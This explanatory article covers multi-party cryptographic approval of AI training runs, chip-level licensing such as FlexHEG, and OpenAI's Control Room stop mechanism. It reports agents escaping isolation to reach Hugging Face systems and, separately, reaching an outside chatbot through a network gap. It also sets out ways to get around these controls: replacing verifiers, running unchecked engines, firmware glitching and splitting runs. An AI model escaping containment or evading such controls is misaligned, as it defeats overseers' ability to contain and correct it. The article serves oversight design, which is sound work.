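# Cryptographic approval of AI training runs by several signers

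## What a quorum-signed training job is and what it is meant to stop

A quorum-signed training job is a computing job that trains an AI model and can start only after a set number of designated people or organisations have signed a description of it. It combines the two-person rule, used for nuclear weapons and large bank transfers, with digital signatures, which let a machine check who agreed to what. Nobody seems to have built such a system for AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, found no prototype.

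Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to train a new model on 8,000 chips for six weeks. She writes a file that lists the code, data, settings, hardware and duration, and submits it to the cluster. The launch software rejects the job because it has no signatures. The company requires signatures from any three of its five named approvers. One signs that afternoon and another the next morning, but the job still does not start. When a third approver signs, the software allows the job to start without an answer from the other two.

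The researcher here is the requester, and her file is the job manifest. The three-of-five rule is a quorum (m-of-n in general), and the software that counts the signatures is the verifier. It reads an approval policy, the data that specifies who the approvers are and how many must sign.

A model acquires its abilities during training. The model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, and a training run repeatedly passes data through it, adjusting the numbers to improve its output. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe training as the part of AI development that uses the most computation, and say that large-scale work often takes thousands of specialised chips (accelerators) in one data centre. This makes the launch of a run a plausible point at which to require approval, because the owner of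 a physical cluster can keep people off it, whereas anyone who has the code, data or finished model can copy those files. Sastry and colleagues discuss sharing the "start switch" among several parties, though they call the proposal speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

### What a signature proves

The approvers sign a short fingerprint of the manifest rather than terabytes of training data. A cryptographic hash function produces this fingerprint by taking a file of any size and returning a string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, lists two properties that such a function should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output. So if the manifest contains the hashes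 of the training code and the dataset, the manifest's hash identifies the exact version of both. If the researcher changes one setting from 0.0003 to 0.003, the manifest has a different hash, and the signatures she collected for the old version are not valid for the new one.

A digital signature ties that hash to a key. Each approver has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Write M for the manifest, H for the hash function, and sk and pk for an approver's private and public keys. Approver i computes

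`s(i) = Sign(sk(i), H(M))`

and the verifier allows the launch only if

`number of distinct approvers i with Verify(pk(i), H(M), s(i)) = true  ≥  m`

When three of five approvers must sign (m = 3, n = 5), an attacker needs three keys to start a job, and a job is blocked only if at least three approvers (n − m + 1) refuse or are unavailable.

The mathematics of a signature cannot show who owns the public key. NIST gives the example of someone who makes a sound key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. Someone therefore has to establish beforehand which key belongs to which person, and the verifier takes the result on trust. The verifier's trust root is the set of public keys it accepts without further proof.

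A valid signature is therefore evidence only that someone, or something, used a particular private key on a particular hash. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) is a one-author draft of a format for recording human approval of what AI agents do. It states that checking a receipt offline does not establish that the approver understood the action, that the action was safe or legal, or that the key is still valid. A signature made by a thief who copied the key, or by the owner under threat, looks the same as one the owner made willingly.

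Software on an untrusted terminal can also display one document and obtain a signature on another. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on proving that a human approved an action, cites older work on this problem. It also raises the concern that a human may hand approval over to an AI agent. The key is then genuine and the screen shows the correct document, but no person has looked at it.

### Why a ticket is weaker

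Many organisations already require approval for risky operations, but they record it in a ticket rather than with cryptographic signatures. Schrock describes the typical approval as a click in a workflow tool, stored in "a mutable application database" that the operator of the approval system controls. Schrock is discussing payments and deleted records, but a cluster that checks such a database before starting a job would have the same weakness. An administrator with write access could change "pending" to "approved" and fill in three names, and the job would start. Unless a separate record captured the edit, an auditor would later find the same row that a genuine approval would have left.

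With signatures, the same administrator can delete or withhold an approval but cannot forge one, because the approvers' private keys were never in the database. To get an unapproved job through, the administrator would have to add an extra public key to the approval policy or replace the verifier with a program that accepts every job. The system is still vulnerable at those two points, but five public keys and one program are probably easier to watch than every row of a ticketing system.

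### Who the quorum is meant to stop

The simplest adversary is a lone employee with ordinary access to the cluster who wants to run a job that colleagues would refuse, or whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of defences against the most capable states, calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most dangerous models. Part of the reasoning is that private companies cannot vet staff well enough to catch a sophisticated adversary's recruit. Two-person authorisation works only if the requester does not count as an approver, a separation that Schrock makes a design goal.

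A senior executive is a harder case, because the people who might object work for the executive. In the companion draft *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, Schrock (2026) applies the two-person rule to every individual, "however senior". Under a quorum the executive has at most one signature, though staff may supply the others under pressure. The executive may also have authority over the engineers who maintain the verifier, and an instruction to switch it off needs no signature unless the system is designed to require one.

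An outsider with stolen credentials might hold a researcher's password and perhaps one approver's key. Here the arithmetic helps the defender, on one condition. Say that each of five keys has a 5% chance of theft in a year and that the thefts are independent (the figure is invented). The chance that a thief ends up with at least three is

`10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012`

or roughly 1 in 860, against 1 in 20 for a single key. If all five keys sit on one server that has the same 5% chance of a break-in, the chance goes straight back to 1 in 20. Nearly all the benefit comes from the independence.

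The newest adversary is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, acting under somebody's account. In a launch system, such an agent appears as a logged-in employee. Thiergart and colleagues plan for developers whose models write and run research experiments themselves, and they class a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat. They leave specific countermeasures to later drafts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around their isolation from the internet, exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. A launch quorum would probably not have prevented this, since the evaluations were OpenAI's own, but it might prevent an agent in that position from starting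 a training job.

It can only do so if the agent cannot both request and approve a job. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for tying an agent's credentials to hardware, distinguishes in every signed message between actions within limits a human set earlier and actions a human specifically approved. In the second case, the message must carry the human's own signature over its hash. Presumably, only this specific human approval should count towards the quorum for a training launch.

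Three colluding approvers can defeat the scheme. Schrock forbids implementers of EP-QUORUM from claiming that it is collusion-proof, and says it does not detect one person enrolled under several identities. Colluding approvers leave their signatures behind, which may deter some of them. Rotating the duty among more people makes a lasting conspiracy harder to arrange. The SL5 draft adopts this measure from an existing NIST control.

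### From request to launch

Whether a quorum requirement works in practice depends on where the signing keys are stored, who can replace the software that checks signatures, and how someone could get the missing approvals through theft or collusion. These questions arise at different steps between the request for a training job and the chips running it.

1. The requester, a person or an automated system, writes the manifest, and software computes its hash. No secret is at stake yet. But a manifest that names "the latest version" of the code, without a hash, lets three honest people sign something that can change afterwards.
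2. The approvers receive the manifest, read it and decide. Collusion enters at this link, and so does deception. Schrock points out that a malicious coordinator could show each approver a different rendering of the same request.
3. Each approver's key signs the hash. The key might live on a laptop, in an employer's cloud account, or in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. Its location largely decides what a thief has to break into. NIST adds a less obvious point: whoever generated the key pair on an approver's behalf knows the private key and could sign in that approver's place.
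4. The verifier checks the signatures against the approval policy. Whoever can replace the verifier, or edit the policy, can do without the approvers. Schrock wants the system that performs the action to run the check itself, because it has no reason to trust the coordinator that gathered the signatures, and wants any missing or unreadable evidence to count as a refusal.
5. The accelerators start work. The verifier's permission has to be the only way to start them; if an engineer can log in to the machines and launch a process by hand, the signatures protect nothing. The question of who can replace the checking software returns here, one layer down. Sastry and colleagues suggest modifying the chips' own software and hardware so that they process only a workload that all parties have signed. They expect hardware checks to resist tampering better, while software checks are more flexible and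 easier for an attacker to modify.

OpenAI has had to decide where in such a chain to put a check, although for a different purpose. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI announced in November 2026. A research job gets an identifier from the service, and any job that involves AI agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is down, the job is not allowed to continue. OpenAI put the check in that software because researchers' code is scattered and changes constantly, whereas requests for model output pass through a few uniform code paths.

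The same reasoning favours placing a launch verifier at a narrow point that every job must pass through. But Control Room, as Raj describes it, is one central service rather than a quorum, and it governs model output rather than the start of training. CIOL notes that a process may keep running after it loses permission, though it gets nothing more from the model.

### Two limits

An owner may be able to avoid the signature requirement by splitting a job into small pieces, because any workable scheme exempts small jobs. Gathering three signatures for every experiment would be impractical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires inspectors' written approval for training runs above a "Monitored Threshold" and leaves smaller runs free of oversight. Ten runs at a fifth of the threshold, each continuing from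 the saved state of the one before, would add up to twice the threshold. A rule could also count the computation used to produce a run's starting point, but then somebody would have to verify where that starting point came from. Splitting a job across machines raises a similar problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, would apply lighter rules to small clusters only after a check that their outgoing bandwidth is too low for them to serve as part of a larger one.

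The other limit is that a valid approval does not prove that the approved code is the code that later runs. The verifier compares hashes at one moment, but the machines might load something else a minute later, or the approved program might fetch more code. Closing this gap takes attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running. Cloud providers already sell attestation to reassure their customers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that it still falls substantially short of withstanding a state with physical access to the chips, though the shortfall is narrowing. Thiergart and colleagues note that code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected environment in the host computer's main processor, not on the accelerator itself, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

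## Proposals to build multi-party approval into AI chips

A verifier that runs as ordinary software on a cluster is only as trustworthy as the cluster's administrators. Several researchers have therefore proposed moving the check into the accelerators, or into hardware attached to them. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which every party must sign a workload. The signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, all with an incentive to judge a run's risk accurately. In the earlier example, all five approvers worked for the company that wanted the run. An outside auditor is harder for an executive to pressure, but the company has to tell the auditor about its plans.

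The proposal would also cover the riskiest inference jobs (jobs that use a finished model). It takes up a few paragraphs in a long survey of policies for computing power by Sastry and colleagues, who call it speculative. They disagree widely about which of the survey's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

As a precedent, Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, locks that several authorised people must open before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. These locks reduce the risk that one person's mistake or malice sets off a weapon, and they make it clearer who is accountable. Requiring several signers to approve a training run has the same aims.

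The comparison is weaker if the owner of an AI cluster wants the lock to fail, since a government wants the locks on its own weapons to work. The cluster's owner may have that motive, keeps the chips in its own building and can spend months attacking one of them. A large run also uses thousands of accelerators that technicians have to repair and replace, so there are far more locks to protect.

Another difference is that people who unlock a warhead know what it does, whereas people who approve a training run have to guess what a model will be able to do before it exists. A run also lasts for weeks, during which somebody could change the code. So the nuclear case shows that governments will accept multi-person control of a dangerous technology, but it is poor evidence that such a lock would work on an owner who didn't want it.

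### How a FlexHEG chip would check a licence

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is designed for AI chips whose owners may try to get around its controls. A three-part report from April 2025, commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, describes it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore inspect a workload and block it. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

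The guarantee processor can require an operating licence, a file signed by some authority, before it allows certain actions. A stricter version would require a licence for any use of the chip. In both versions, the authority has power because the licence expires. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a "stop" command, but blocking a renewal would only shut down the owner's own hardware.

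If large runs need a licence, the processors must be able to detect a large run, even though each one monitors only its own chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, describes a way to count operations across many chips. The processors send a record of the work done so far along with the data. A simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 instead of 3,000. Records that identify the source of each piece of work avoid this error.

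A signed record can also accompany data that leaves a job. A run that continues from an earlier model could then include that model's count. This would help against an owner who splits one big run into several small ones, but only if the earlier model was also trained on FlexHEG chips.

A general licence lets a developer that has passed an audit train whatever it likes until the licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a stricter rule, under which certain types of run can proceed only if one or more authorities have signed that specific run. This is the closest thing in the design to a quorum-signed training job. A plausible implementation would put the hash of the job manifest in the licence and have the guarantee processors compare the manifest with the code and data they observe. The same device would then check the signatures and monitor the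 run, which should reduce the risk that the code that runs differs from the code that people approved.

The design leaves open how many governments must sign. The chip could require a licence from any one of a set of governments, from a majority or from all of them. Requiring only one suits licences for ordinary use, where the worry is that a hostile government will switch off somebody's data centre. A rule meant to prevent dangerous training runs needs more signatures, because otherwise one friendly government could license anything. FlexHEG's designers present multi-state approval of large runs as an option if other measures fail to calm a rivalry between states.

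### Who can rewrite the check

The guarantee processor runs firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and someone must be able to update it to fix bugs and change the rules. Whoever can sign an update can remove the licence check. A phone or laptop typically accepts new firmware if it is signed with the manufacturer's key. If an AI chip worked the same way, one person with that key could bypass a rule that five governments must approve every run, by installing firmware that accepts any licence.

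Petrie and Aarne would instead require k of n parties to sign each firmware update, and they give pseudocode for the check. The processor counts signatures on the firmware the same way a launch verifier counts them on a manifest. It skips any signer who is not on its list or has already been counted, and accepts the update when it reaches k valid signatures. They suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of signers, or the number required for later updates.

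A launch quorum protects against a coalition only if the update quorum is at least as large. If five of seven governments must license a run but only four must approve new firmware, four governments that cannot find a fifth could install firmware that requires only four signatures and then license the run themselves. The lower requirement for settings creates a similar risk if the size of run that requires a licence counts as a setting, because a small majority could raise that threshold until no run needs approval.

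An update also has to reach the chips, and an owner who prefers the old rules might delay it. If a thief stole one government's signing key and the others approved an update removing that key from the list, any chip without the update would still accept the thief's signature. Petrie and Aarne would use the operating licence to make owners update. Each licence would specify a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor would block the chip if its firmware were older or if a secure clock showed that the licence had expired. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for operators. The licences could arrive by any route, so even a cluster with no internet connection could receive them.

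*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the report, considers the case where the signers are rival states. In its basic arrangement, every approver must sign any change to the rules, and each version of the firmware expires after a set period, such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one. Without that option, a single state could refuse to sign anything, let every chip lock down, and demand concessions.

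Letting a single approver extend an old version of the rules creates a weakness. After all the approvers sign stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old version for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. Requiring two signatures out of three makes this harder, but then two states could withhold their signatures to extract concessions from the third. Another remedy would keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details need further research.

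The same problem would affect licences for training runs. A signed licence proves that its signers approved one run, but it is no evidence that they have not secretly approved another. Petrie and Aarne say that proving an update was never signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

An attacker with physical access may not need signatures. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack on devices that check their firmware's signature when they start up. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check. A chip without protection against this accepts the replaced firmware. Adding more signers does not prevent this attack, which is why so much of the FlexHEG design concerns the enclosure.

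### A licence check in about 9,000 gates

A different approach is to build the check into the AI chip's own circuits. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) first proposed a firmware version, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. He estimated that existing chips with the right security features could support it within a year, and public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100 had those features. Attacks on the scheme might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. But the scheme had only one regulator, so anyone who stole its key or compromised one official could license every chip.

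*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the firmware with thousands of independent "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block checks for an up-to-date licence and stops an essential operation if it finds none. If an attacker disables one block, thousands of others still work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the circuit. The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors per block. A random number generator of about 70 transistors produces a nonce, a number used only once, to prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. The factory fixes the public keys in read-only memory when it makes the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls and the chip starts producing errors.

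Ten thousand 40,000-transistor blocks would total 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the roughly 80 billion in an H100.

The design is incomplete as a launch quorum because its licence permits an amount of use and lets the owner decide what to run. A signer would therefore approve chip time rather than a particular manifest. Several signers could probably share control without much new circuitry. Each block could check more than one signature, or the signers could jointly produce a threshold signature, which the chip would verify like an ordinary signature.

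Because the keys are fixed, nobody can sign an update that substitutes more lenient approvers. However, a stolen key can't be removed either, so the chip will accept its signatures for as long as the chip works. According to the survey, Petrie's blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary, while FlexHEG's guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure.

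### How far off a working system is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey published in April 2026, grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. It gives multi-party control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative", defined as a concept without a clear path to implementation. Chip licensing without the multi-party element gets a higher grade. According to the survey, developers could build on existing commercial security features in the near term, but licensing that can resist a determined state still requires research. The grades are one author's reading of the literature. He took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and did not test any hardware.

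The survey lists four open questions about multi-party control: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer does not respond, who chooses the signers, and how much delay the approvals add. Treating silence as refusal lets a required signer block a run by ignoring the request, while treating it as consent lets an attacker obtain approval by cutting off the signer's connection. Delay before a run may not matter much, since two days adds little to a six-week run. But hardware fails during long runs, and requiring new signatures after every restart would mean keeping signers on call at night. A sensible licence would presumably cover restarts of the same manifest.

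No published prototype seems to have followed the survey. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since only a few months have passed and a company or government could build one without announcing it. Work on the underlying hardware also suggests that none exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many of the technologies for checking how states use AI chips still need to be built or stress-tested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists tampering, privacy, cost and lead time among the unsolved problems for chip licensing and related mechanisms.

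Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Adding parts to existing machines, or changing their firmware, might take two to four years if it went smoothly. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks doubtful.

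### Vetoes

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal lets any one signer block a training run, since every signer must approve it. This can be seen as spreading power, because no lone actor can start a run that puts everyone else at risk, but also as giving enormous power to each party that can block a technical advance. They cite cases in which well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto held up desirable projects, including some that served the veto's own purpose.

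Some people would consider this power the purpose of multi-party approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a mutual veto on new types of training run as a way to preserve the balance of power between states. States that had fallen behind could threaten a veto to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, and would rarely have to carry out the threat. Whether this is extortion or fair bargaining depends on whether one thinks other countries are entitled to a say in the run.

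Requiring a majority of signers instead of all of them would remove each signer's veto, but it would let a majority act against a minority. The same report gives the example of a voting bloc that passes rules to throttle a type of chip used mainly by one state. It predicts that major states will negotiate for enough votes to block such rules, which would bring the veto back. The example concerns votes on rules, but a bloc could also refuse to license one country's runs. The problem is milder inside a single company or country, because a board or a court can overrule an unreasonable signer.

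Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules. For example, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, rather than to approve each training run. Work would then continue unless several parties agreed to stop it. This protects developers from a single obstructive signer, but it lets a dangerous run go ahead while the signers argue.

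Requiring unanimity also lets the most cautious approver decide what anybody may train, but it lets the approver most relaxed about risk decide how strict the rules are, because any approver can block a run or a new restriction. A designer might therefore require a majority to license a run and unanimity to change the firmware, which would also keep the update quorum at least as large as the launch quorum. However, a single signer could then block the repair of a security flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign the repair, while everyone else remains bound by the rules.

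The report uses a simple model to ask when rival states would keep to an agreement. Set the value of staying in the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. Let U be the value of winning a race to dominate AI, p the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

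`U × (1 − p) × q < 1`

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is the better choice only if q is above about 0.74. These values of U and p are assumptions, and the threshold is sensitive to U, falling to about 0.56 at U = 2.

A serious argument against putting a multi-state lock on chips is that it may raise q in the model. If a state breaks an agreement that relies on monitoring alone, its rivals can respond at once with unrestricted hardware. If their chips enforce the rules, they first have to find a way to unlock them, which gives the cheating state more time. The report therefore considers agreements based on monitoring likely to be more stable, provided that monitoring is enough to deal with the risks.

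### Trade secrets

Signers need to know something about a training run to make an informed decision, but each additional signer is another possible source of leaks. Sastry and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly keep the details of training secret, including the amount of computing power used, and that some details are known to only a few employees. The amount of computing power alone could help a rival estimate the cost of matching a model.

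They recommend carefully limiting what signers see. FlexHEG could help, because guarantee processors could combine detailed records into one signed claim, such as that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. This works only for computation that has already happened, so a signer who must decide before launch has to rely on a plan.

Sastry and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for plans. These proofs show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might give the signers only the hash of a manifest and a proof that the hidden manifest requests less than an agreed amount of computing power and lists only datasets that an auditor has checked. They say such proofs may be possible and call for more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an earlier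 judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for verifying training itself. That judgement may not apply to a proof about a short manifest, which should take far less computation than a proof about weeks of training.

Finding a statement worth proving is harder. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified technical fact, such as a limit on the number of operations, needs separate analysis to show that it addresses the danger people care about. A proof can establish that a run is below a limit or uses approved data, but if the signers must judge whether the code is safe to run, somebody they trust will have to read it.

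## What AI developers and security standards require now

Chips that check signatures are years away, so for now controls on training have to consist of software and company procedure. OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is a working example of such software. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

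### How a stop order takes effect

Control Room's check takes place in the inference engine, the software that runs a model on the chips and returns its output. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. A stop order applies to a job's identifier, so it cuts off that job on every engine and leaves the other jobs running.

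Cutting off a model's output can also halt training, at least in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the inference engine stops producing new attempts, there is nothing to score and the run stalls. OpenAI's *Control Room* covers this sampling for training. It would presumably not stop the earlier phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset, because that phase doesn't need an inference engine in the same way.

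OpenAI says a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. Checking with the central service for every request would create too much traffic, so the system caches permissions and reuses them for a short time. If an engine obtained permission just before the stop order, the job can continue until that permission expires. At hypothetical rates, a job with 1,000 agents each producing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second could produce another 1.75 million tokens in 35 seconds, which shows why OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

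A cached permission works much like the operating licence in the FlexHEG design, since both expire unless renewed. But OpenAI controls both the service and the engines, so its permissions can last seconds rather than months.

Diario TI reports that, at the time of the announcement, OpenAI already refused all requests while Control Room was down for research on its most advanced models, and expected to extend this rule to its other research within days. Under this rule, anyone who can take down the service can stop a great deal of research. A launch verifier could follow the same rule with less disruption, because an outage would delay new jobs but need not interrupt a run that had already started.

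### Who approves the job

The published accounts describe how OpenAI stops a job in much more detail than how it approves the job's safety case. Neither Diario TI nor Raj gives a number of approvers or mentions cryptographic signatures. They also don't say whether Control Room itself refuses an identifier to a job without a safety case or whether OpenAI enforces that requirement another way.

It also matters whether the approval covers an exact version of the job, because OpenAI's researchers change their code often. If a safety case refers only to "the coding experiment", a researcher could change the experiment after approval and keep the same identifier. Tying the identifier to the hash of a job manifest would prevent this, but neither account describes such a link.

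In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. Six weeks later, it described approved safety cases as a condition for research jobs that involve AI agents. The "safety case" attached to a job still seems likely to be less rigorous than the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI had given as its model, although the framework may have advanced quickly.

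Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. These three bodies don't form a quorum, because leadership can reject a safeguard however many advisers recommend it. The board committee might intervene, but its oversight is different from a signature that the launch software has to receive.

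OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days after the Control Room announcement, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Training happens during the research stage, so the first review can keep a dangerous model away from employees and customers but comes too late to prevent its training. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than requiring the group's consent.

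OpenAI has also made decisions about individual jobs. During the August pause, it stopped jobs on research clusters that used its most advanced models and could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. So a developer can examine jobs one at a time and delay an important run, even when the delay is expensive. But whoever can impose such a pause may also be able to lift it alone, whereas a quorum would require several people to agree before the run could begin.

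### Starting should be harder than stopping

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than the 35 seconds Control Room needs to act on the decision. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. CIOL reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert. It was expected to stop automatically but did not, which led to what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

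OpenAI had described a rule for such cases in August. If an alert pointed to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Help Net Security also reports a 30-minute target for issuing the alert, which would allow about an hour in total before a stop. The September alert came well within its target, so nearly all the delay was in the decision. If the August rule applied to that alert, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

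Control Room shortens this delay only if a person or program sends the order to stop. A researcher can send it, and so can the monitor, an AI model that examines the behaviour of the model in training. An automatic order could have ended the September run within a minute of the alert, but the run would still have lasted two and a half hours if the order had depended on staff who were just as confused.

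This is a reason to use different rules for starting and stopping a quorum-signed training job. Requiring three approvers to start a six-week run might add two days, but requiring the same three to stop it could leave a dangerous run going while someone tries to wake them up. One approver or an automatic monitor should therefore be able to stop a run. A careless or malicious person could then interrupt useful work, but a developer that regularly saves the model's state would lose only the work since the last save.

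Restarting a run that an approver stopped for safety reasons should probably require a new quorum, unlike restarting one after a hardware failure. The approvers now have evidence they did not have when they signed, and the stop would have little force if an engineer could restart the run alone.

Monitoring also catches problems that approvers could not have found in the manifest. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's behaviour during the run and add an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the inference they cover, according to Help Net Security. But the monitors may miss problems, and Control Room does nothing about an incident nobody has detected.

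### Engines that skip the check

Control Room depends on every research engine containing the check. Someone who starts an engine without it, or disables it in an existing one, can get output without permission. OpenAI continuously searches for such engines using ordinary programs and AI agents. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published an independent security assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system.

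Someone who can replace the verifier can start an unauthorised engine, and a sweep finds it only afterwards. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the sweep runs and whether that person can hide the engine from it. Control Room's rule of refusing requests during an outage doesn't help here, because the altered engine never contacts the service.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) calls for accelerators to run signed code, which could prevent some of these bypasses. An accelerator that accepts only signed programs would reject an engine an employee had altered, unless the employee could also get the altered version signed. The code-signing key then becomes as sensitive as the firmware keys in the FlexHEG design.

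Signed code is also different from a signed training job. A company might sign its standard training program once and use it for hundreds of runs, with different data and amounts of computing power. The signature would show that the program was authentic, but not that anyone had approved a particular run.

### A second person for access to weights

The SL5 draft's two-person rule applies to privileged actions, especially those involving "covered models" and the keys that protect them. Operations on a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, also require a custodian with a high security clearance. Anthropic, another AI developer, has published a similar control requiring two-party authorisation for access to its own models' weights.

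These rules are aimed mainly at theft and tampering. A rule about access to weights would not cover the launch of a run that trains a model from scratch, because there are no weights yet. But reinforcement learning normally starts from an existing model, and the training software has to load that model's weights. A two-person rule that covered access by software as well as by people could therefore require a second person's consent for many important runs. But that person might approve only the use of the weights, without reviewing what the run would do.

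The strength of a two-person rule also depends on how many people can serve as the second person. Suppose that any two of 50 employees can authorise an operation, and that a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them, independently. (These figures are invented.) The chance that it recruits at least two is

`1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.089`

or about 9%. If only five employees are eligible, the chance is about 0.1%. Both arrangements require two people, but the larger group gives the attacker many more pairs to work with.

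Requiring a custodian reduces this risk without limiting the second role to a handful of people. If three of the 50 employees are custodians, and every operation needs one of them plus anyone else, the attacker's chance falls from about 9% to about 1.1%. It should fall further if the clearance process makes custodians harder to recruit. But all three custodians might be on holiday, or one might get used to approving whatever the others send. The calculation assumes that the people are independent, which may not be true if they share a manager or a computer system.

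The SL5 draft allows enforcement through either split knowledge or an approval workflow. With split knowledge, each person holds part of a secret, such as half of a passphrase, and the operation needs both parts. In an approval workflow, software blocks the operation until two people approve it. The workflow is easier to use and can show each person the details of the request, but an administrator may be able to forge the second approval, as they might on a ticket. Split knowledge prevents that forgery because the administrator doesn't have the other person's part of the secret.

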